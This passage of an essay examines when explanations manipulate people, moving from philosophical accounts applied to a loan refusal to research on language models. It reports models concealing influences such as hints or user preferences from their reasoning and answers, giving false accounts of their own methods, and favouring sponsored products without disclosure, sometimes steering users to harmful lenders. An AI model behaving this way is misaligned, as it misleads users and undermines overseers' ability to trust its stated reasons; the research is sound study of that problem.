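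The philosopher Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation by the mistakes it induces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these can be false beliefs, unwarranted emotions, attention to the wrong things, or choices against the person's own better judgement. The letter about income could therefore manipulate Alice even if she believed nothing false, by fixing her attention on earning more when moving house was the easier way to qualify.

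### Wang's argument about credit scores

In all of these examples, the explanation leaves something out. Wang (2022) argues in *Transparency as Manipulation?* that even true and informative disclosures can manipulate people. If so, a faithful explanation might not be enough to protect them.

Wang's main example is FICO, a credit score that more than 90% of US lenders use. The public can find out what categories of data go into the score, where the data come from and which facts count. The argument below draws on Klenk's reconstruction.

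1. Published information about the score tells people what raises or lowers it, such as whether they pay their bills on time.
2. Together, these factors describe an ideal borrower. Since a good score brings rewards, people try to match the description.
3. People gradually come to see the norms as natural and necessary, and the score as scientific and neutral. They become less likely to ask whether it is arbitrary, discriminatory or unfair.
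4. This benefits lenders, who can make more money from disciplined borrowers at a lower risk of default.
5. Exploiting people's weaknesses to steer them towards one's own ends is manipulation, at least when one side has much more power.
6. So publishing the factors can be manipulation.

Wang calls the change in how people see the norms "objectification". Whether disclosure has this effect is an empirical question. Klenk sets it aside and says several questions about it remain open. Disclosure can also have the opposite effect. If the lender shows Alice the full calculation, she learns about the postcode penalty and may well decide it is unfair.

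The claim about lenders' profits also needs more support. Wang suggests that lenders can charge disciplined borrowers higher interest, but borrowers with better scores usually get lower rates. Lenders do benefit when people borrow and repay on time, and so do many borrowers.

### Nozick's test

In a 2022 reply to Wang, Ulrik Franke does not dispute that people with interests of their own created the norms of credit scoring, or that the norms look more inevitable than they are. But it does not follow that the norms are bad, or that anyone would be better off without them. Two readers could accept all of Wang's facts and still disagree about whether to overhaul the FICO score or make only small changes.

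To help people decide how much to worry, Franke uses a test that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981. Under this test, an act is in equilibrium for a person if it meets two conditions.

- She does it or wants to do it.
- If she knew what caused her to want it, she would still want it as much.

Franke applies the test to two things a borrower might do after reading about the FICO score. Suppose she plans to buy something with her credit card because she has read that some extra debt won't hurt her score if she makes her payments on time. She then learns that this is because lenders earn interest on such debt. If she would owe €1,000 for a year at 20% interest, the purchase would cost her an extra €200. She might now prefer to pay from her savings, in which case her original plan was in disequilibrium.

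Suppose instead that she plans to pay her card bill on time because she has read that late payments lower her score. She then learns that the score penalises late payment because lenders would go bankrupt if borrowers stopped paying. She probably still wants to pay on time, because she benefits from living in a society where people can borrow. Her plan is therefore in equilibrium, even though it came from the same disclosure and the same self-interested lenders.

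The test works equally well for omissions. Suppose Alice reads "With €15,000 more you would have qualified" and decides to work longer hours for her present employer, partly because the letter mentioned only income. If she then learned that an unlisted postcode would bring her to 11 points, she might drop the plan if she rents and could easily move, but would probably keep to it if she owns her flat and intends to stay.

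Alice also decided not to complain, and the same discovery might change her mind about that even if she owns her flat. The omission can thus leave her plan to earn more in equilibrium but her decision not to complain in disequilibrium. This matches the earlier finding that a detail can matter for contesting a refusal even when it doesn't matter for reapplying.

The test is reliable only if Alice knows enough. If she first learned only that the lender wanted to avoid complaints, she might angrily give up the extra hours, then later realize that they were her best option despite the lender's motive. Nozick deals with such reversals by requiring that she know enough that learning more would not change her mind.

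Franke offers the test as a guide to how much each person should care, not as a definition of manipulation. The test cannot define manipulation on its own, because an explanation can also fail it through an innocent mistake. If the lender's staff left out the postcode because they trusted a faulty surrogate model, Alice would still change her plans on learning the truth, but nobody would have manipulated her.

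### Happy slaves and political duties

Wang replied in 2023 that Franke had treated manipulation as too personal a matter. Franke had pointed out that people cannot examine the causes of everything they do, and that acting without thinking is often useful. Wang agrees that nobody has to reflect on every detail of life, but thinks people must keep the capacity to reflect when they want to, because democracy depends on it. Wang therefore argues that society has a duty to build algorithmic systems that let this capacity develop, even if many people do not mind losing it.

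He compares such people to the slaves whom some accounts of nineteenth-century America describe as joyful and well treated. Even if some slaves did feel happy, slavery was inherently immoral and had to be abolished.

This example exposes a serious weakness in Nozick's test. Someone whose outlook has adapted to an unjust system may learn how that happened and still endorse the result. A borrower who thinks of her credit score as a measure of her character might hear Wang's whole argument and still want to improve her score just as much. Wang would regard her as the person the system has shaped most successfully, yet her acts would be in equilibrium and so pass Nozick's test.

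However, the comparison with slavery does not establish that publishing the FICO factors is wrong. Slavery is unjust whatever anyone thinks of it, whereas the dispute here is over whether the disclosure does any wrong. Wang says manipulation is inherently immoral because it exploits people's vulnerabilities for the manipulator's benefit, but this answers Franke only if the disclosure exploits a vulnerability.

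Wang also raises two more familiar worries, which do not depend on anyone coming to see a norm as natural. Companies can manipulate people by changing how they present choices. They can also use transparency to reassure the public and regulators, a danger that Wang takes from Weller. Here he cites the projects that Google and Facebook set up to make their algorithms more explicable.

### Klenk's repair

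Klenk agrees with Wang's conclusion but thinks Wang's account of manipulation cannot support it. Klenk considers two ways to connect objectification with exploiting a vulnerability.

On one reading, getting people to see a norm as objective is itself a way of exploiting them. Klenk replies that people routinely follow norms and treat them as objective, often usefully. If this tendency is a vulnerability, it is unclear why other universal traits, such as the inclination to help others, are not vulnerabilities too. The harms of an unexamined norm, such as false beliefs, also arise when nobody has power over anyone else, although Wang considers unequal power essential.

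On the other reading, objectification merely helps to cause exploitation later. Klenk supposes that the information about FICO is accurate and that people who act on it get better scores. If the scoring system is unfair, the unfairness lies in the system and would exist without the disclosure. Someone might object that disclosure locks people into the system by making it look natural. Klenk responds that this leaves them no worse off than before. They miss a possible improvement, which he does not count as harm.

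That response depends on a narrow idea of harm. If reassuring publicity prevents a reform that would have passed next year, it seems to have harmed the people the reform would have helped. But Klenk also points out that nobody has shown that keeping an unfair system secret would end it sooner, and this is the better argument. Alice would struggle to campaign against a list of postcodes she had never heard of.

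On Klenk's own account, whether the disclosure is manipulative depends on why its provider chose that way of informing people. A company may decide to be transparent for ethical reasons and then choose between a text and a video. Choosing the video because it will win favour with users is manipulative, but choosing an identical video because people learn more from it is not. Similarly, a provider might give information about the FICO score as a good-faith answer to "How do I get a good score?" or "How does this system decide?", or simply to make people believe that the score is good.

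Klenk judges manipulation strictly by the provider's motives. A sincere attempt to reveal reasons is not manipulative even if it fails, but an attempt to do something else that happens to reveal reasons is. Revealing reasons does not have to be the provider's only or main aim. He tentatively suggests that this aim must influence the provider's choice of means enough that the provider would have chosen the same means in a range of other circumstances.

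A lender's staff can check a draft refusal letter by asking whether they would switch to a different wording if they found that it would explain the refusal better but lead to more complaints. If they would not, the aim of informing applicants does not determine the wording.

Klenk's account may well be too broad. His examples of suspect motives include complying with regulations and using a feature because it came with a software library. An employee who copies a legally required paragraph into a letter may not care whether it helps anyone, but it seems strange to call this manipulation. Klenk could reply that his definition does not apply because the employee is not trying to influence the applicant. That reply is less convincing for a lender that gives clear and useful reasons purely to attract customers. Klenk (2024) accepts in *Rethinking Manipulation* that avoiding an overly broad category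 remains a key challenge.

### Two concepts of liberty

Franke returned to the debate with *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty* (2024), which draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative and positive liberty. Negative liberty is freedom from outside constraints, while positive liberty is the ability to live as one's higher or more rational self would choose. Franke thinks that efforts to stop manipulative transparency amount to promoting positive liberty. Like Berlin, he fears that officials who claim to know what someone's higher self wants can end up imposing their own preferences, because this is much harder to know than what is stopping her from acting.

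The danger in lending is that a regulator might decide that Alice's true self would save up instead of borrowing, and forbid the lender to tell her how to qualify for a loan. This would protect her from an influence by keeping her ignorant.

Klenk replies that his account does not require this. Revealing reasons to someone largely means giving her good information, which serves negative liberty. "The output of the algorithm determines your credit rating" is accurate, but useless to a person who does not know what a credit rating is. A deployer can improve that sentence without deciding what she ought to want. Klenk adds that his account concerns how people come to hold beliefs and desires, not which ones they should hold. It also leaves open whether a particular case of manipulation is permissible, so anyone who wants to ban it needs a further argument.

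Klenk's argument is stronger in the case of Alice's letter, because a rule that lenders must name every factor that counted against an applicant only adds to what she can consider. Franke's worry is a stronger objection to Wang, who wants society to protect people's critical faculties even when they are content. It also applies to any test that relies on what people would want if they thought more clearly.

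### When an omission is manipulation

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) examines people who leave out true information for what they consider good reasons. He calls this "rational manipulation" when five conditions hold.

1. The speaker is trying to persuade the listener of something.
2. The speaker believes it is true and justified.
3. The speaker knows a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
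4. The speaker deliberately leaves this fact out, for fear that it would mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

Suppose one of the lender's advisers phones Alice, who rents. He thinks she should try to earn more. She could also qualify by moving, but rents in unlisted postcodes are €400 a month higher, and he worries that she would move anyway, so he doesn't mention her postcode. She gets a raise, then her loan, and pays €4,800 a year less in rent than if she had moved. The adviser meant well and his omission helped her, but he meets all five of Breakey's conditions.

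Breakey considers such omissions wrong because they work only if the listener does not know about them, and so fail what he calls a "sunlight test". The adviser could not say, "I'm leaving out one way to qualify because I think you would choose it unwisely," and expect Alice not to ask what it was. The adviser could honestly have told her about the postcode and the higher rents and let her work out whether moving was worthwhile.

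Some omissions are not manipulative. A speaker with limited time may concentrate on the most important points. Jurors know that lawyers may be holding something back, because judges tell them that certain kinds of evidence are inadmissible. Customers expect a salesperson to present only the favourable facts. A shop's product recommendation arguably falls under this last exception, but a refusal letter does not, because the lender presents it as an account of a decision. Breakey warns that manipulation can occur when the speaker and the audience have different ideas of the speaker's role.

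An explanation can therefore leave something out without being manipulative. The lender does not manipulate anyone by leaving out the name of its programming language, or by leaving out the postcode after Alice has said she only wants to hear about income.

An explanation can be manipulative without omitting anything. *Manipulation By Mislaid Priorities* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2021) describes manipulation that uses only the order of truthful information. The published version, *Misprioritized Information* (2023), explains that consumers read only part of what is available, so a firm can harm them by putting first the information that earns it the most, even if other information matters more to them. The same can happen with legally required warnings.

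A loan document might open by saying that there is no application fee, which saves the customer €50, and disclose on page nine an early repayment charge that will cost her €400. She may know that lenders put their best news first, but she doesn't know what is on page nine or whether it is worth reading that far, and the same is true of every other document she receives. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar conclude that the tactic works even on people who are rational and aware of it. This is a problem for accounts of manipulation that require hidden influence or human weakness.

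A lender has to put something first, but it does not have to choose the order that costs its customers the most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other. One passenger uses this to bump a rival for a job out of the door, so that the rival will be late for his interview. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse that bump.

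### Wording that nobody chose

Lenders can also leave the choice of wording to software. Suppose a program sends 1,000 refused applicants a letter that names every factor and another 1,000 a letter that names only income. Eighty people in the first group complain, and 30 in the second. The program is instructed to minimise complaints, so it then sends every refused applicant the letter that names only income. The engineer who wrote the instructions never thought about postcodes, and nobody at the lender intended to hide them.

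Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, so they do not fit many cases involving the algorithms that select social media posts and advertisements. He recommends asking instead how these algorithms affect people's autonomy. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* proposes a concept of manipulation that requires no intention, and it identifies the algorithm itself as the manipulator. It still holds companies responsible for taking precautions before they release such algorithms.

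Klenk extends his account to cover the function of a design as well as anyone's intentions. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping customers from leaving, whether or not any one employee meant it to. The letter about income likewise has the function of reducing complaints, because the program selected it for that effect, regardless of whether it reveals reasons to applicants.

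The same program could have served a different purpose. Suppose that independent reviewers find 50 mistakes in each group of 1,000 refusals, and that the complaints break down as follows.

| | Complaints about the 50 mistaken refusals | Complaints about the 950 correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Letter naming every factor | 30 (60%) | 50 (5%) |
| Letter naming only income | 5 (10%) | 25 (3%) |

A program told to maximise the difference between the two percentages would keep the letter that names every factor. It would then be selecting letters by how well they help people recognise a mistake. Automated testing is therefore not manipulative in itself, and a lender that wants to avoid manipulation has to check what its tests measure.

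### Five hard cases

The accounts agree on obvious cases but not on these. "Yes" means that the account would count the case as manipulation.

| Case | Hidden influence | Exploited vulnerability | Indifference to revealing reasons | Nozick's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An empty reason, meant to soothe | Yes, if Alice does not notice its purpose | Yes, if it works through unthinking habit | Yes | Fails if she would otherwise have complained |
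| A true reason that the lender gives because it keeps customers | Yes, if she cannot tell why she got that reason | Doubtful, since trusting a formal letter is hardly a weakness | Yes, even if the reason helps her | Fails only if knowing the rest would change her plans |
| The letter about income that automated testing selected | Unclear, since nobody meant to hide anything | Unclear, since the software may have found a weakness that nobody knows about | Yes, because of its function | Fails only if knowing the rest would change her plans |
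| The adviser's kind omission | Yes | Doubtful, since he is serving her interests | Yes, since he chose his words to keep a reason from her | Passes if she would still prefer not to move |
| Full disclosure with the costly fact on page nine | Doubtful, since everything is there to read | No, since it works on rational readers | Yes, if the lender chose the order for profit | Fails if she would not have taken the loan |

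Klenk's account produces the most consistent results, but it doesn't distinguish a lender that gives Alice the most useful reason out of a commercial motive from one that reassures her without telling her anything useful. Nozick's test separates these two cases but can't separate manipulation from an honest mistake, which Klenk's account can.

### A combined test

For explanations of automated decisions, the best test combines them. An explanation is manipulative if both of these conditions hold.

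1. The deployer, or a process it set up, selected the content or form of the explanation for its effect on the recipient, and not because it would show her the reasons that matter for her purpose.
2. If the recipient knew what had influenced her, including anything the explanation left out or buried, she would no longer want to act as she does.

The lender's empty sentence is manipulative if it stops Alice from making a complaint she would otherwise have made. If it annoys her and she complains anyway, the lender has only attempted to manipulate her. A true reason that keeps her as a customer is manipulative if it leads her away from a better option, but not if she would have stayed even if she had known all the facts. Klenk would disagree about that last case. He cites a politician who uses sound arguments only because they happen to win voters over, and considers her manipulative. That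 may be a fair criticism of her character, but her voters have little reason to complain.

Under the combined test, the automatically selected letter manipulates only some of its recipients. Applicants who could easily move, or whose address is out of date, would act differently if they knew about the postcode penalty. A lender can't interview every applicant, but it can show the full calculation to a sample and see how many change their plans. The loan document with the charge on page nine is manipulative if the lender chose the order for profit and the charge would have put the customer off.

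Whether the adviser's kind omission was manipulative depends on what Alice would have done after seeing the rents. If she would have stayed put, he did not manipulate her, though he took a decision that was hers to make. If she would have moved, perhaps to be nearer her family, he did manipulate her, despite his good intentions. Those intentions may still count in his favour. Many philosophers hold that manipulation is always or usually wrong to some degree but that other considerations can outweigh the wrong, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

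To be beneficial, an explanation that passes the test must also be accurate and complete enough for the recipient's purpose. A well-meaning lender can fail to meet this requirement without manipulating anyone.

Some philosophers doubt that any such test can succeed. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions, only features that are present to varying degrees, such as hidden methods and unwanted effects. The combined test does not cover everything that people call manipulation, such as nagging. Anne Barnhill suggests a more practical approach, which is to identify the feature of an influence that prompts the accusation and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. The two conditions do this reasonably well for Alice's letter.

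A more damaging objection comes from Wang's happy slaves. The second condition depends on what the recipient would want, which a successful manipulator may also have shaped. If years of advice about credit scores have convinced Alice that people from certain neighbourhoods deserve a penalty, she won't object when she learns about hers, so by the combined test nobody has manipulated her.

The lender could ask people who have never received its letters whether they would act differently once they knew about the penalty. This works unless nearly everyone, and not just the lender's customers, has absorbed its outlook, as Wang believes has happened with the FICO score. The remaining option is to ask what Alice would want if she were thinking more critically, but then somebody has to decide what that would be, and Franke does not trust anyone to use that power well. The test is therefore much more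 reliable for a specific omission, such as a missing postcode, than for norms that a whole society takes for granted.

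## Language models that explain their own answers

Suppose the lender replaces its points rule with a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model reads Alice's application, refuses it and writes, "Your income is too low for this loan." No employee chose those words. Nobody at the lender can tell from the model's billions of internal numbers whether Alice's postcode affected the decision, so even an honest lender would not know whether the explanation was true.

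### Where the explanation comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates which tokens are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It generates explanations of its answers the same way.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer can depend on this reasoning because the model calculates the answer from all the preceding text. A reason that the model gives after its answer cannot have affected that answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses two equations to describe explanations given after the answer.

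Decision: Y = f(X, U₁)

Explanation: Z = g(X, Y, U₂)

Here X is the prompt, such as Alice's application, Y is the decision and Z is the explanation. U₁ and U₂ are unobserved influences, such as patterns in the training data and chance in picking tokens. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the explanation depends on the application and the refusal, but not directly on the hidden influences behind the refusal. An outsider who saw the application and the refusal could write a similar explanation. Low income is a common reason for refusing a loan, so an explanation that cites it is plausible whether or not it is accurate.

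Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. If the lender asks for reasons when it tests the model but only for a yes or no when it processes applications, the decisions it tests may differ from the ones applicants receive.

Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to make models interpretable. Of the 42 medical AI papers in that sample, 16 did so.

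### The hint test

Researchers test whether explanations leave out real influences by adding a known influence and checking whether it appears in the explanation. The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. These features systematically changed the models' answers but did not appear in the written reasoning.

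Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses a typical version of the test.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Disclosure rate = cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ cases in which the hint changed the answer

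If the hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of them, the disclosure rate is 25%. The lender could run the same test by changing only the postcode on old applications and, wherever the decision changed, checking whether the model's explanation mentioned the address.

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known results in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. The paper tested models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved disclosure only modestly before the gains levelled off.

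Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six similar hints. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not disclose hints noticeably more often.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice Anthropic's figure, but this is weak evidence that the model had become more likely to disclose hints. Young used more explicit hints and a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgement, and the model may have been updated. Comparisons within Young's study are more reliable. DeepSeek's newer model disclosed hints more often than DeepSeek-R1, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did so more often than the older QwQ-32B (68.3% versus 56.3%).

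The results also depend on how disclosure is judged. Young used two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, Young first searched for keywords such as "professor", and a panel of three models judged only the unclear cases.

| What the hint claimed | Disclosure judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure judged by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
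| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The largest gap is for expert opinion. A word search finds the professor in the model's reasoning even when the model argues for the answer on other grounds and never states that the professor's opinion changed its answer. A lender could likewise list Alice's address in its letter among the facts it considered, without saying that the address decided her case.

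Young also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers, which are often all that a user reads. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, not to justify it. Even so, if a deployer shows people only the answer, they may not learn that the hint influenced it.

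### Influences the user cannot see

In most hint tests, the hint is in the user's message, so the user already knows about it. But assistants increasingly read emails, notes and browsing histories, and a user may not realise that something in them shaped the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions where a user's preferences might sway the answer. One scenario was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model learned the user's political views either from the user's message or from a software tool that fetched the information. The information was either a plain summary of those views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

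The reasoning counted as disclosure only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views, not if it merely mentioned them. The researchers calculated how often a model followed the preference without disclosing that it had done so.

Hidden tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − disclosure rate)

If half of a model's answers follow the preference and this is disclosed in the reasoning for 40% of those, the remaining 60% are hidden tailoring, which amounts to 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all answers.

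All 15 models disclosed less when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less when they had to infer the preference, so disclosure was lowest where the user would most need it. The gap in disclosure between the two sources ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. An instruction to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed this gap in only seven models.

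The exact disclosure rates are less certain. A model can agree with the user for independent reasons, and then it has no tailoring to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model had taken a firm position without the information, but could not eliminate it. A second AI judge found higher disclosure rates for every model but the same overall pattern.

### Does the test overstate the problem?

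Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests make written reasoning look worse than it is, because they confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. No short text could report everything in a model's computation, so an explanation that omits the hint may still be accurate in what it does report. In the terms used for Alice's letters, they are defending the accuracy of the reasoning, not its completeness.

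They support this with an experiment on three small models. Under the usual test, at least 80% of the models' reasoning counted as unfaithful. They had each model answer the same question many times and checked whether any attempt mentioned the hint. One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or visual markings.

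However, a user normally gets one explanation, not 16. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but a single explanation would omit it 87% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint can act partly through the reasoning. Alice's postcode might lead the lender's model to focus on her short time in the job, and that might lead it to refuse her. Her time in the job would then have contributed to the refusal, as explained, but she would not learn that she would have got the loan at another address.

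METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) makes a different objection. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that the usual hints, such as "the answer is C", are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down, and so has no need to mention them. METR also tested clues that models could decipher only by reasoning in writing. In 21,272 runs with these clues, it found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

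METR's standard for faithfulness is lenient. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. METR counts this reasoning as faithful in a relaxed sense because it includes all the steps, although the dream story is false. That is reasonable for METR's purpose, which is to let developers detect dangerous planning. A separate AI system that read only the question, the reasoning and the answer identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not.

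But the influences that matter most to someone like Alice are often trivial in METR's sense, because a postcode, a foreign-sounding name or a note that an airline is a sponsor can affect a model's answer without any written reasoning. METR's results are therefore much less reassuring about simple prejudice than about complicated schemes.

Planted hints may also be a poor guide to ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance what influenced the model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions instead. A model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", with different reasoning each time. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better, though not perfectly.

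Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, went further by running experiments on real conversations. In one, Google's Gemma 3 said that a short piece of code generated random numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. An AI investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had misled the model. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only 1 of 30 with the neutral names "a" and "b".

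The researchers then trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. The trained models improved on new conversations and on hint tests, which were not part of their training. Training on hints alone seems to transfer less well. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that raised scores by 35 percentage points on a hint test but by only 2 on more general questions.

### A false account of addition

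A model that leaves out a hint gives an incomplete explanation. A model can also describe a method it did not use. A clear example comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traces the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it adds 36 and 59.

The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated the total at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

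When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from texts that teach addition, while it developed its own method separately in training.

The main fault of the schoolbook account is that it is false, though it also leaves out the two paths. Comparing answers would not reveal this, because the schoolbook method also gives 95. Comparing outputs would likewise not reveal the fault in the surrogate that used applicants' bank branch. The false account of the addition is harmless because the user wants the right total and can check it, but a refused applicant who gets an equally tidy and false account has no such check.

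### Looking inside when the explanation fails

Anthropic could expose the false account because it had examined the model's internal workings. It is hard to test whether such methods help in general, since researchers rarely know the true rule a model follows. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training models to follow a known rule.

Researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each copy followed a random rule that used one to four of those facts. A third of the copies learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned no explanations, and the rest learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different facts. In a scenario about safety policies, for instance, a model that based its decisions on the level of oversight, logging and risk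 would cite the user's authorisation, the user's trust score and the complexity of the request.

An AI investigator saw ten decisions by each copy and had to predict that copy's decisions in other cases. Sometimes the investigator also received the copy's explanations or the results of an internal analysis. The table gives the shares of correct predictions, each with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

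| What the investigator received | Truthful explanations | No explanations taught | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and the best internal analysis | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Truthful explanations helped most, adding almost nine points. When the explanations were misleading, the best internal analysis still added nearly four points. This analysis estimates how much each input contributes to the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Circuit tracing, which maps the connections between a model's internal features, gave no reliable benefit, and neither did several other popular tools. Zhong and colleagues found that those tools mostly detected which facts the model was reading about rather than which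 facts decided the case.

The investigator also did much worse as the rules became more complicated. With the best internal analysis and no explanations, it predicted 96.6% of decisions correctly when the rule used one fact but only 60.8% when it used four. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since the two possible decisions were about equally common.

Karvonen and colleagues obtained a similar result using transcripts of real conversations. They asked an AI system to predict from each transcript whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features did not improve the system's predictions. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the cause and the effect, but one tool's outputs stated a causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where one existed. The study did not include the kind of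 analysis that worked best in Pando.

Pando uses a small model and artificial rules, so real models are probably harder to analyse. It also tests inaccuracy but not omission, since none of the copies learned to give an incomplete explanation, such as one naming only two of the three facts that affected a decision. An investigator might find an incomplete explanation harder to detect than a wholly false one, because it would fit many of the decisions.

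### Assistants that recommend products

Companies have begun to earn money from chatbot advertisements, and an assistant's operator can give it instructions that the user does not see. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. They used such instructions to tell each model to prioritise airlines that paid the company a commission, but left it some discretion. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so brand could not explain a consistent preference for them.

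When a sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative, 18 of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time. In another experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor, and most models often also brought up a sponsored flight. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but on average 65% of these replies did not disclose the sponsorship, and 21% left out the price.

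A model that rarely favoured sponsors did not necessarily disclose sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive sponsored flight only 28% of the time, among the lowest rates, but it left out the sponsorship 98% of the time when it mentioned a sponsored alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive flight 83% of the time, but left out the sponsorship in about 37% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored alternative.

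Such a reply is a half-truth, because a customer who reads that a flight is direct and leaves at a convenient time will assume that the assistant picked it for those reasons. The consequences can be worse than an expensive ticket. GPT-5.1 recommended the sponsor 71% of the time when it was a service likely to harm the user, such as a predatory lender. Someone who has just been refused a bank loan could easily ask an assistant where else to borrow.

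All of these models now have successors, and the researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves, so the figures do not describe any company's current service. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the study on 12 models and found that a user's short request for a table removed the effect, except for harmful products. But users have to suspect a problem before they would think to ask for a table.

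In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), few participants noticed undisclosed advertising in a chatbot's replies, and participants found one such chatbot more credible because the products it mentioned looked like sources. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured the effect on choices. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 frequent readers pick a book to keep. A reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

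| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

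The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. One possible reason is that a reader who sees a label learns that the book is sponsored, but not that the chatbot would have described it less warmly without a sponsor, or that another book suited her request better.

Participants could swap their book for $1. They could decide again after learning which books had sponsors and what the chatbot had been doing, which was in effect Nozick's test. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had faced a persuasive chatbot, and by 1.2 points in the search group, which was not significant. Most participants did not change their minds, but only 30% to 39% of each group had kept the book initially, and people have little reason to reconsider a choice about a book worth about a dollar.

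### What companies say they disclose

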